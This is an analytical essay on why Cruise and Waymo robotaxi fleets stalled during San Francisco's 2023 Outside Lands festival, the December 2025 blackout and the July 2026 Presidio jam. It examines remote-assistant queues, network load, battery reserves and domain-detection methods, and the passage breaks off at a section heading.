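On Friday 11 August 2023, the day after the state's utilities commission voted to let Cruise and Waymo expand, a group of Cruise cars stopped on two narrow streets in North Beach. Jalopnik's *Ten Cruise Robotaxis Block Traffic Just Days After Expanding Operations* reports that they stopped just after 11 p.m., around Vallejo Street and Grant Avenue. The three-day Outside Lands music festival was under way in Golden Gate Park, about four miles away according to NBC Bay Area.

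Most reports put the number of cars at about ten, though they relied largely on bystanders' videos. NBC Bay Area counted nearly a dozen, and a reporter on a later KQED programme remembered five or six. Cruise said the cars were moving again after about 15 minutes, while InsideEVs' *Cruise AV Robotaxis Block SF Street, Connectivity Issues Blamed* gives about 20 minutes.

Cruise changed its explanation within five days. At first it blamed the Outside Lands festival for using up wireless bandwidth. Its government affairs manager told Aaron Peskin, a city supervisor, that the festival had affected "LTE cell connectivity and ability for RA [remote assistance] advisors to route cars", according to The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach*. The San Francisco Chronicle's *Cruise blames Outside Lands for driverless car traffic fiasco in San Francisco*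 (2023) reported that police confirmed the festival crowd had caused the connection problems.

On 16 August Cruise gave a different account, reported in KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023). A pedestrian had deliberately obstructed one car, which stopped and waited for a remote adviser. More pedestrians then got in its way, and other Cruise cars that were picking up or dropping off passengers queued behind it. Cruise also said that limited bandwidth had slowed its advisers' guidance to several cars. The headline therefore goes further than Cruise's new account, in which the network no longer stopped the first car but still helped to keep the cars there.

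Peskin replied that, however the cars got stuck, Cruise had admitted its staff couldn't communicate with them quickly enough to move them. Nobody seems to have disputed that the network was slow, though people disagreed about how much that mattered.

Things were worse near the park, where Fortune (2023) reports that several driverless cars stalled as people were leaving the concert. A police officer took control of one Cruise car and drove it out of the way but couldn't move the others, and the street ended up closed. Cruise said its field teams had to move several cars because of the data lag and the size of the crowd.

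### How a festival reaches a junction four miles away

A robotaxi doesn't need a phone network to steer or brake. Cruise said its cars could keep driving without help from remote advisers, and would try to pull off the road if the network failed. The network matters once a car is stuck:

1. Thousands of phones share the same masts, which have limited capacity. People uploading concert videos compete with cars that are trying to send pictures to a remote adviser.
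2. A car meets a person who won't move out of its way, so it stops and requests help.
3. The pictures arrive late. By the time the adviser's answer gets back, the scene may have changed, and the adviser has to look again.
4. The car waits. Other drivers pull up behind it and leave it no room to reverse, and more robotaxis join the queue.
5. The company sends someone to move the car, and that person has to get through the same traffic.

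This explains the stalled cars near the park better than the ones in North Beach, because phones in Golden Gate Park don't normally use masts four miles away. Cruise did not explain how the festival could affect cars that far away. Some of the crowd may have travelled to North Beach and added to the load on masts there, since the company said many of its riders that night were festival-goers. Masts in different districts may also share equipment deeper in a carrier's network.

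A shortage of free advisers is another possible link between the park and North Beach. SFist (2023) quotes someone who heard on a radio scanner that all of Cruise's agents were busy and that North Beach would have to wait. In a hypothetical case, 20 advisers who spend two minutes on each request can clear 600 an hour, but only 200 if the lag stretches each request to six minutes. A car on Grant Avenue could then wait a long time even with a perfect signal, because the advisers would still be dealing with cars at the park.

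Tests on ordinary nights would rarely reveal the problem. Suppose one trip in 100 needs remote help and the network is too slow one time in 1,000. If the two are independent, only one trip in 100,000 will need help and fail to get it. On a festival night, the crowd makes both more likely. If one trip in ten needs help and the network is too slow one time in five, one trip in 50 will need help and fail to get it, which is 2,000 times the ordinary rate.

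### Waymo in the Presidio, 4 July 2026

More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026 to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge, which was closed to traffic. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in and around the Presidio, the parkland at the southern end of the bridge, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

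More than 30 robotaxis blocked parking for hours in the only parking area for the show, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). In *Waymo robotaxis disabled and towed during San Francisco's July 4 gridlock*, Alvarez (2026) counts over a dozen that seemed to be disabled, many of them Jaguar I-PACEs. These counts may overlap, so they can't be added together.

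Far fewer cars may have run out of charge, since a car with plenty of charge can still be stuck behind one that has none. NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported that Waymo said extreme congestion had caused some cars to run flat while idling. Waymo has not said how many, according to SFist's *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (2026).

That seems to have happened at Lake and Arguello Streets, just outside the Presidio. According to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026), a disabled Waymo stood in the road and other Waymos lined up behind it instead of driving around it. Human drivers slowly realised that the robotaxis weren't moving and overtook them one by one, but by then the queue stretched far into the park.

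Other drivers got past the disabled car, so the waiting robotaxis had room to pass too. Their software may have classified it as queueing traffic, or the planner may have been too conservative about overtaking. The company could in principle have alerted them that the car ahead was disabled, but this needs a connection, and many people in the area said they had lost phone service. Phil Koopman, who has studied automated driving for more than 20 years, told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications can't get help. He added that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once. A similar backlog had built up during the December 2025 blackout.

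Waymo was not the only cause of the jam. Rafael Mandelman, president of the Board of Supervisors, called the stalled cars one part of a "stew of bad things". Uber, a competitor, blamed Waymo in an email to the supervisors, and said that at 9 p.m. 66% of its own drivers in the Presidio were going 10 miles per hour or less. That was twice as bad as on the Saturday of the previous year's Fleet Week, when an air show fills the same area. The figure doesn't show who caused the jam.

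Clearing the cars also depended on the roads. City officials said tow trucks took hours to reach the cars through the same congestion (CBS News, *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*). Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that the manual overrides reportedly "did not work as designed" (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic*, 2026). A flat battery is one possible explanation, since an override can't move a car without power.

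### How long a battery lasts in a traffic jam

Waymo uses only electric cars, and they have to keep their computers and sensors running even when stopped in traffic. An ordinary electric car uses very little energy at a standstill because its motor isn't turning, and some SFist readers doubted that an electric car could easily run out of charge in traffic.

Let *R* be the energy in the battery when the jam begins, *H* the energy needed to drive back to the depot, and *P* the power the car draws while stationary. The car can wait up to (*R* − *H*) / *P* hours and still get back, and its battery goes flat after *R* / *P* hours.

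These figures are assumptions, not Waymo's. The battery holds 80 kilowatt-hours (kWh), and the company calls the car back to charge when 15% is left, so *R* is 12 kWh. The depot is 10 miles away and the car uses 0.4 kWh per mile, so *H* is 4 kWh. The computers, sensors and air conditioning together draw 2.5 kilowatts (kW). If the car gets stuck just as it starts back to the depot, it can wait (12 − 4) / 2.5 = 3.2 hours and still get there, and its battery runs out after 12 / 2.5 = 4.8 hours.

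| Car | Charge at start of jam | Power at standstill | Can still reach depot after waiting | Flat after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi at its reserve | 12 kWh | 2.5 kW | up to 3.2 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Robotaxi at its reserve, higher power use | 12 kWh | 4 kW | up to 2 hours | 3 hours |
| Robotaxi, half charged | 40 kWh | 2.5 kW | up to 14.4 hours | 16 hours |
| Ordinary electric car | 12 kWh | 0.5 kW | up to 16 hours | 24 hours |

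Witnesses in San Francisco described robotaxis that sat motionless for hours. On these assumptions, a jam of three to five hours would drain only cars that were already low on charge, while a half-charged car would last until the next day. This is consistent with some cars running out that night and others not.

A reserve based only on the distance to the depot leaves out the time a car may spend standing still. To sit through a jam of *T* hours and still reach the depot, the car needs *H* + *P* × *T*, where *H* is the energy for the drive back and *P* is the power it draws while stationary. For five hours at 2.5 kW, that is 16.5 kWh, or about 21% of the battery instead of 15%. At 4 kW, it is 24 kWh, or 30%. The company could raise the reserve for a single evening, which is much easier than training a car to recognise wet concrete, but more cars would then be charging when demand is high.

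### Foreseeable, but whose job was it?

Both companies knew about the events in advance. Cruise and Waymo had planned to operate at Outside Lands on all three days, according to SFist, and concert crowds are well known to overload phone networks. The Fourth of July has a fixed date, and the Presidio had designated drop-off and pick-up points for rideshares that night, according to Underscore SF, so somebody had planned for the traffic. The crowd was bigger than expected, so people could reasonably have misjudged the size of the jam, but they should have known that one was possible.

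The link between the park and North Beach is the best candidate for a condition nobody could have named. An engineer preparing for Outside Lands would probably have listed "slow network near the festival", but might not have thought of a blocked street four miles away. A general requirement that a car leave the traffic lane when it can't reach an adviser could still have covered it. Cruise said its cars would attempt this, yet videos showed them in the middle of Grant Avenue with their hazard lights on. Cruise therefore had a required behaviour for lost connections, but the cars either didn't apply it or had nowhere to pull over.

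The Presidio jam was a known problem, but responsibility for it was split among several organisations. The city plans fireworks and street closures, but Lurie has little authority to set standards for driverless cars. State agencies have that authority but don't organise the city's events. In his letter, Lurie wrote that California's rules don't adequately address how the cars operate in "major incidents, planned or not."

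Waymo decides where its cars go and when they charge. In the safety plan it filed in January, it said it reduces the number of cars near known events, so it had accepted at least some responsibility for managing this risk. It has not said how many cars it held back on 4 July, or whether it had a rule about battery charge for long jams. If it had no such rule, the specification gap was in its instructions for running the fleet, not in those for driving a car. Better perception or steering can't help a car that is hemmed in on all sides, so the operator has to send it with more charge or keep it out of the area.

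Lurie asked the state to make companies "demonstrate major event operational readiness through testing and exercises" before they deploy, according to EVwire. World Journal's *Waymo國慶日堵塞交通 掀新一輪無人車監管討論* reports that he also wants them to reroute cars in real time, remove disabled ones quickly and share live data with the city. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported other big events, including the NBA All-Star Weekend and World Cup matches.

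### Keeping cars away by the calendar

When Fleet Week returned, San Francisco showed that excluding robotaxis on a schedule was practical. The city's transport agency announced that robotaxis would have to stay out of much of the northern waterfront from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m., Friday to Sunday, and that none would serve the Presidio. Taxis, Uber and Lyft could still go in.

A similar boundary on 4 July would have kept Waymo's cars out of the parking area. It might not have prevented the blockage at Lake and Arguello, which is outside the Presidio, and a boundary around Golden Gate Park in 2023 would not have covered North Beach. The date of a mass event is known in advance, but someone still has to work out how far the traffic and network trouble will spread.

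California's emergency geofencing law was no substitute because it took effect only three days before the fireworks. With 30 business days allowed for setup, a city that applied on the first day might have had to wait until mid-August.

Mandelman has suggested that state regulators ban Waymo from the streets during major events. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who commented on the flood pauses, objects to both lasting bans and lasting pauses because a janitor still has to get home in the middle of the night. Passengers who switch to Uber during a ban also take up about as much road, although an Uber driver can steer around a stalled car without waiting for a signal.

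## Many cars failing together: the San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Unlike Fleet Week, which the city could plan for, the blackout came without warning. Traffic lights went out, and Waymo cars stopped with their hazard lights blinking, some just before junctions and others in the middle of them.

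A *common-cause failure* is one event that disables many vehicles at once. Plans that assume cars get into difficulty independently don't account for it. Suppose 800 cars each have a 1% chance of needing a minute of remote help in any given minute. They would make an average of eight requests a minute, and 20 assistants would be overloaded for only about one minute every eight days. If a blackout raises every car's chance to 5% at once, the average rises to 40 requests a minute, and the 20 assistants fall behind almost immediately.

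### Why the cars ask about a dark signal

Waymo's cars take turns with other traffic at a dark signal, as at a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first waits for a remote assistant to confirm that it should go. Waymo has not published what triggers these requests. A signal that has failed on only one side of a junction is dangerous because cross-traffic that still has a green light won't stop to take turns. Low sun or a tall lorry can also hide a working lamp. A remote assistant can check the camera feeds to see what the other drivers are doing.

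Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, said the company had set up these checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. When an outage affects few cars, the checks need few assistants. If each car in a blacked-out area reached a dark signal every 15 minutes and took up one minute of an assistant's time there, 30 cars would keep two assistants busy, while 480 cars would need 32.

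Most requests for help don't hold a car up in this way. In a letter about remote assistance dated 17 February 2026 and published by Senator Markey's office, Waymo said its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an assistant answers. A slow answer may therefore not matter for an ordinary request, but at a dark traffic signal it leaves the car standing in traffic.

### Saturday 20 December, hour by hour

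The fullest accounts are Waymo's filing of 30 January 2026 with the utilities commission and the city's response two weeks later, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The response also gives the views of the police, the fire department and the emergency dispatchers. The San Francisco Chronicle obtained the mayor's text messages to Waymo, and Mass Transit carries its story as *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

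| Time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it | SFMTA |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own buildings have lost power | Waymo |
| About 3 p.m. | City dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline for first responders | SFMTA |
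| 4 p.m. | Waymo tells the Chronicle that its cars are still serving the city | Mass Transit |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual volume | Waymo |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff ask Waymo to move a car that has stopped an ambulance near Natoma and 7th Streets | SFMTA |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car blocking Grant Avenue, near a burning building; ten minutes later one is still on hold | SFMTA |
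| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the Grant Avenue car | Mass Transit |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends passenger service | Waymo |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of driverless-car incidents than at any other time that day | SFMTA |
| 8:24 p.m. | Mawakana tells Lurie that "all locations are clear" | Mass Transit |

By Waymo's account, the cars had little trouble with dark signals for the first few hours, so something must have changed at about 5 p.m., a few minutes after sunset. A dead lamp is probably harder to tell from a hidden one at night, especially with the street lights out, so cars that had handled dark signals on their own in daylight may have started requesting remote help. Waymo hasn't said that darkness mattered. Traffic may also have worsened over several hours of blackout, which would have made it harder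 for a car to work out whose turn it was.

After Waymo suspended passenger trips at 5:55 p.m., its cars still had to park or drive back to a depot, often through the same dark junctions. In one widely shared video, the scene outside the depot at 14th and Folsom Streets was described as "absolute mayhem". This traffic may explain why the city's reports peaked after the suspension, though some callers may also have been reporting cars that had been stuck for a while.

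The mayor seems not to have been told promptly about the suspension. More than two hours after it began, he was still asking Mawakana whether the cars were off the roads completely. She replied that trips had ended and that every car had pulled over or was returning to base. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon, except where the power was still out.

### How many cars stopped?

Several accounts of the blackout report a count of more than 1,500 stops as the number of robotaxis that stalled. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes.

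Waymo reported in its filing that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. It had only about 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco at the time, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The 829 cars had 1,593 *stoppage events*, the utilities commission's term for stops of at least 120 seconds in which a car can't proceed without outside help. That is an average of 1.9 per car, but the filing doesn't give the number of cars that stopped, so some may have stopped several times and others not at all.

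Not all of the 1,593 stops happened at dark signals. Waymo says some may have come from erratic human driving, ordinary merges or waiting behind another stationary vehicle. It also argues that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. That is fair, but a car waiting behind another Waymo that is waiting for an answer is still part of the blackout problem.

More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. This is encouraging, but the percentage is a poor measure of the delays, because a car that drove on after two minutes counts the same as one that drove on after 40. Each of the 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes, so the cars were stationary for more than 53 hours in total. Waymo has not published the durations.

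Waymo's roadside crews or tow trucks had to retrieve the rest. Waymo told KQED there were 62 such retrievals, while SFCTA gives at least 63. Both numbers fit Waymo's filing, since 4% of 1,593 is about 64. According to the filing, the retrievals include cars that had parked out of the way, so not all of them were blocking a street.

The city counted differently again and found 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It merged repeated calls about the same incident and left out complaints without a location. A quarter of the incidents involved more than one car. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of records that the magazine Fast Company obtained, describes six Waymo cars blocking a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and another seven blocking a road at Alamo Square. A cluster of seven cars could produce one city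 report and seven stoppage events, so 42 and 1,593 could both be correct.

### Where Waymo and the city disagree

Waymo's statement that the early hours went smoothly is the hardest to reconcile with the city's records. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, told supervisors that trouble with the driverless fleet began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. The car at the substation was in the way by about 2:20 p.m., almost three hours before Waymo says requests surged. But the filing refers only to notable issues with dark signals, so both accounts could be true if that car stopped for another reason, such as the fire or the traffic around it.

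Waymo and the city also disagree about how often emergency crews had to move the cars. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders switched off the automated driving and moved a car by hand. City records show at least four incidents in which responders relocated one, and SFMTA thinks that is probably an undercount because crews in an emergency have more urgent work than filling in forms. Part of the gap could come from different definitions of relocating a car. An officer who gets a stuck car moved by talking to Waymo through the car's speaker might count as having relocated it without touching the controls.

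City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and the city says they spent a large majority of that time on hold. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. If that was a single call, the other 30 averaged less than three and a half minutes, so the long wait was exceptional. But dispatchers made those calls on a day when emergency calls from the public were about 40% above average. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, told the supervisors' hearing on 2 March that "we did not perform well in that regard".

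The hotline had already failed in a smaller emergency on 8 June 2025. Dispatchers made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. California's requirement that companies answer such calls within 30 seconds did not take effect until July 2026, after the blackout.

The most serious recorded delay was to the ambulance near Natoma and 7th Streets. Dispatchers sent it at 5:14 p.m., and it arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA's account doesn't include the patient's condition or whether the delay caused harm. At Grant Avenue, the first fire crew got through in four minutes, but the Waymo car blocked a later unit. The city had messaged robotaxi companies as soon as it dispatched the crew at 5:32 p.m., telling them to avoid the area, and sent a second message five minutes later.

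In seven of the 42 incidents, Waymo cars blocked vehicles of Muni, the city's bus and tram service, and held one up for 41 minutes. The power cut also disrupted Muni directly, so the robotaxis caused only part of its delays that day.

### How many assistants did the dark signals need?

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The previous December the fleet was somewhat smaller, at more than 2,500 cars. Waymo has not said how many assistants were working on the night of the blackout.

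The number of assistants that dark signals keep busy is

crossings per minute × requests per crossing × minutes per request.

Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Over the 11 hours from noon, 7,000 crossings average about 10.6 a minute. If every crossing prompted one request and each request took a minute, about 11 assistants would be busy. The 70 assistants can easily handle that if most are free, but if 60 are already helping other cars, the remaining ten can't quite keep up, and the queue grows by 0.6 cars a minute. After about 33 minutes, 20 cars are waiting and each new one waits two minutes, long enough to count as a stoppage event.

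The crossings were surely not spread evenly, so the next table also includes a peak rate of three times the average. All the table's inputs are assumptions except the average rate of crossings.

| Crossings per minute | Requests per crossing | Time per request | Assistants busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.6 (average) | 1 | 10 seconds | 2 |
| 10.6 (average) | 1 | 1 minute | 11 |
| 32 (peak) | 0.2 | 1 minute | 6 |
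| 32 (peak) | 1 | 1 minute | 32 |
| 32 (peak) | 1 | 2 minutes | 64 |
| 32 (peak) | 1.5 | 2 minutes | 96 |

These assumptions are all reasonable, and the number of assistants needed under them ranges from two to 96. With 60 assistants free, a backlog forms only in the last two rows. With ten free, one forms in four of the six. In the fourth row, 32 requests then arrive each minute and the assistants clear ten, so 220 cars are waiting within ten minutes. The queue would eventually level off, because a waiting car can't reach another dark signal, but by then a large part of the fleet would be standing still.

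The number of assistants who could have helped was also below 70. Waymo wrote in its letter that the system sends each request only to someone certified for that type of task. The 70 include the Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, the police and towing, and was busy that evening. Cars in Phoenix, Los Angeles and other cities still needed help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered the senator disclosed how often its cars request help. Without that figure, nobody outside Waymo can say how many assistants were free.

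The backlog is puzzling because Waymo says its assistants normally answer in seconds. If all 829 cars had asked for help at once, 70 available assistants taking ten seconds per answer would have cleared the queue in about two minutes. At a minute per answer, it would have taken them about 12 minutes. Yet the car blocking the ambulance was still there 27 minutes after the first call about it, and delays were bad enough that Waymo suspended service. Something must have been much worse than on a normal day, whether the number of available assistants, the time per answer, the number of repeat requests, or the car's ability to use the answer.

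Repeat requests could have made the backlog much worse. As with the festival crowds in 2023, the scene can change before an answer arrives, and the car then has to send another request. This happens more often as the queue grows, and each repeat request makes the queue longer. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who also commented on the flood pauses, suspected something similar in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He writes that robotaxi companies often have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than the staff can handle, and that this can create "spiraling delays".

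Smith was also struck by pictures of Waymo cars blocking one another. Suppose one car has stopped in the middle of a junction and another is waiting behind it. If an assistant answers the second car first, that car still can't move, and the minute spent on it is wasted. Answering the front car first would free both. A system that treats every car separately can't prioritize the front car, so adding assistants might shorten the queue without clearing the street quickly.

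### Did the mobile network fail?

The first explanation from outside Waymo came within days, when Axios reported that the outage had knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and that several experts suspected the cars had stopped because they lost contact with their remote assistants. Waymo has since blamed the volume of requests and has not mentioned a network failure in its blog post or its filing.

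Some evidence counts against a complete loss of contact. Waymo saw requests rise at about 5 p.m., so many cars could still send them. The company also says that a car that loses its connection can keep driving to find a suitable place to pull over. Cars that stood in the middle of junctions were not doing this, so they were more likely still connected and waiting for an answer. This inference is fairly weak, because Cruise described a similar design in 2023 and its cars still stopped in the road in North Beach.

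A partial failure of the mobile network is quite possible. Mobile masts commonly have backup batteries that last a few hours, so some masts could have lost power late in the afternoon, when the requests surged. The remaining masts would then have had to carry more traffic, and pictures would have arrived more slowly, making every request take longer. In the table, increasing the length of a request from one minute to two raises the peak from 32 busy assistants to 64. A weak network would therefore look like a shortage of staff in Waymo's records unless the company measured the delay in each connection separately. The carriers and Waymo presumably have that data, but none of it is public.

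Smith also raised the possibility that assistants could reach the cars but the cars rejected their suggestions. Waymo's software can reject any suggestion it classifies as unsafe. This is normally a sensible safeguard, but on a gridlocked street the software might reject several suggestions in a row. Waymo hasn't mentioned this as a cause, but no public information rules it out.

### A rule that suited a smaller fleet

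Waymo had foreseen that traffic lights could go dark, and it had a rule for this that mostly worked for a single car at a single junction. Waymo says its cars recognised dark signals in the vast majority of cases and crossed more than 7,000 of them.

The cars that asked for help and then waited were doing what their designers had told them to do, unlike the cars in the decision failures described earlier, which broke their written rules. One could still call the waiting a decision failure, because some cars probably had no need to ask. Waymo's letter says that a car may request help "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed". William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been free to proceed without asking.

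The fault was in the rule that a car must ask a person before crossing. Asking first makes sense when an answer takes ten seconds, but waiting ten minutes for one is a hazard, so the rule should change. It could have included a time limit and an instruction for what to do when the limit ran out, such as crossing cautiously or getting out of the lane. Waymo has not said whether its rule had a limit, but its filing describes cars that "remained stationary". Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live lane until a person answers, in a way a human driver would not, is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4.

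More staff would also have helped, if the network was working. Waymo tells the senator that it staffs its shifts by forecasting requests by city, time of day and expected mileage. If one of its four operations centres goes down, the others take over. These are sound precautions against losing assistants and against a busy Saturday night, but neither is designed for hundreds of cars requesting help with the same problem within an hour. Staffing for the worst row of the table would take 96 people for dark signals alone, more than the entire shift, and they would have nothing to do on most days of the year.

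A company can also reduce the demand on its assistants. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, wrote in its letter to Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more staff or move work to another centre if needed. That is a written requirement for the whole fleet, and Waymo seems to have lacked an effective one on 20 December. Waymo could suspend service, but did so almost an hour after the requests surged and almost three hours after its depot lost power. The Zoox letter dates from March 2026, so it doesn't show that Zoox would have coped better in December.

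The repair test doesn't identify a single cause. A time limit, surer recognition of dark signals, more available assistants or an earlier suspension might each have prevented most of the backlog. The failure is still best described as a specification gap at fleet level. Waymo had specified what one car should do at a dark signal but, as far as anyone can tell, not what the fleet should do when hundreds of cars reached dark signals together. Understaffing resulted from that gap, because Waymo could not staff for a surge it hadn't planned for.

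Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge". Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the federal regulator, told Axios that it was "not an edge case", because California loses power all the time. She is right that power cuts are common, though few darken a third of a city. But people had also foreseen the particular way this one went wrong. Smith and another law professor, Matthew Wansley, had already called for emergency planning that accounted for overwhelmed remote assistants. In late 2024, a federal advisory committee had recommended "break-the-glass plans" for emergencies.

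### Alerts and blackout regions

Waymo has made two changes to reduce the backlog. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now triggers an internal alert so that staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out and send that information to the cars, so that they make fewer requests.

The second change should work well because a car's report of a dead traffic light is much more likely to be correct in a blackout. Suppose that on an ordinary day one light in 10,000 is dead, and that the software wrongly reports a working light as dead equally often. Half of its dead-light reports are then false, so it makes sense for the car to ask a person to confirm them. In a blackout region where 90% of the lights are dead, more than 99.99% of these reports are correct, so the car no longer needs confirmation even though its cameras haven't improved.

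This removes doubt about whether the light is dead, but it doesn't help a car decide whose turn it is in a gridlocked junction or follow hand signals from police, who directed traffic at some junctions that day. Waymo's cars still had trouble with hand signals in 2026. Somebody also has to mark the region quickly. On 20 December the first signals failed about five hours before the surge, which would have been enough time, but an earthquake could cut power to the whole city in seconds.

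Waymo told supervisors at the hearing that it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, though Cooper couldn't say how many people it had added. SFCTA reports further training for hotline staff and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. At the hearing, Waymo would not commit to feeding the city's messages about areas to avoid directly into its software.

The fleet has kept growing, to more than 4,000 cars according to GSMinfo. At that size, Waymo would need about 93 assistants on duty to maintain February's ratio of one assistant per 43 cars. It could need fewer if each car requested help less often. Waymo says the rate of requests per car has fallen materially over time, but it won't publish the numbers.

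No later blackout on this scale seems to have tested the changes. The jam in the Presidio on 4 July 2026 put the assistants under pressure again, but crowds, flat batteries and poor phone service caused it, so it provides little evidence about whether marking a blackout region works. Philip Koopman, an automated-driving researcher, suggested to Axios that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. A drill could at least test the alert and the assistants' queue before another blackout.

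Both state regulators said in December 2025 that they were looking into the incident, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that Waymo's representative, citing trade secrets, declined to say how many cars had stalled or give a timeline at a utilities commission conference on 9 January. Three weeks later the company voluntarily disclosed the stoppage figures and said it saw no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its current rulemaking.

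The city disagrees and wants the state to require companies to prepare emergency plans that scale with fleet size and test them in exercises with local agencies. Koopman and Cummings have similarly called for extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. Neither regulator appears to have published findings on what caused the backlog. The utilities commission receives detailed stoppage reports from Waymo, but the company's confidentiality claims have kept the city from seeing where each car stopped and for how long.

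## What a car should do when no rule fits

Nobody can write a rule for every street scene, so engineers usually also give the car a general instruction to stop or ask a person when it is unsure. The Waymo cars that waited at dark junctions during the blackout were following this kind of instruction. If the instruction works, a car with no rule for wet concrete is delayed by only a few minutes.

The argument for it has four premises:

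1. The car can tell that it is in doubt.
2. Stopping is safer than continuing.
3. Help arrives soon.
4. One car's stop does not affect other cars.

All four usually hold on an ordinary day. If a car's software can't interpret a badly parked lorry, the car stops behind it, gets an answer within seconds and drives around it.

### How a car could detect that it has left its domain

A *direct check* compares a measurement with a written limit, such as the current rainfall with the heaviest rain in the operational design domain (ODD). Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance wrote numerical limits for a self-parking car and refined them by fitting a decision tree (a set of if-then rules learned from data) to simulated drives. In one range of light, fog and sun angle, the car was inside its domain at up to 43.79 km/h and outside it above that speed. Under another rule in the same list, though, the car was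 inside again above 56.64 km/h if the rain was no heavier than 1.84 cm an hour. Speeding up doesn't make a car safer, so engineers would have to review limits learned this way before using them. A direct check also covers only the conditions that somebody has listed.

An *uncertainty estimate* comes from the neural network that interprets the scene. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same image through the network several times with a random part of the network switched off each time. Uncertainty is high if 20 runs put the probability of "road" anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9, and low if all 20 give about 0.95. Their software combines this estimate with the current weather and light in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, to calculate how far to trust the object detector.

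When harm requires two failures at once, the method starts by multiplying their probabilities. That would understate the risk from fresh concrete, which can cause errors in a camera and a lidar at the same time.

A *detector of unfamiliar input*, such as the anomaly detector discussed for wet concrete, measures how much a scene differs from the network's training examples.

None of these methods catches a confident error. On a freshly concreted street on a dry afternoon, rain, fog, light and speed are all within their limits. Every dropout run may return "road" at about 0.95, because all the runs use what the network learned from the same pictures. The detector of unfamiliar input has little to flag, because fresh concrete looks so much like road. Checking the network's scores against reality on ordinary streets wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a score of 0.95 can be right 95 times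 in 100 overall and still be wrong every time on fresh concrete.

Some arithmetic shows how much this limits the general instruction. Let *d* be the share of dangerous unlisted scenes in which the car registers doubt, and *f* the share of those in which its fallback fails anyway. The share of scenes that end badly is

(1 − *d*) + *d* × *f*.

If a car recognizes 70% of the situations that no rule fits, its fallback fails in 10% of those, and every situation it misses ends badly, then 37% end badly overall. A perfect fallback would reduce this only to 30%, while recognizing 90% of the situations and keeping the imperfect fallback would reduce it to 19%. No robotaxi company seems to have published its recognition rate or its fallback failure rate.

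### Why stopping can add danger

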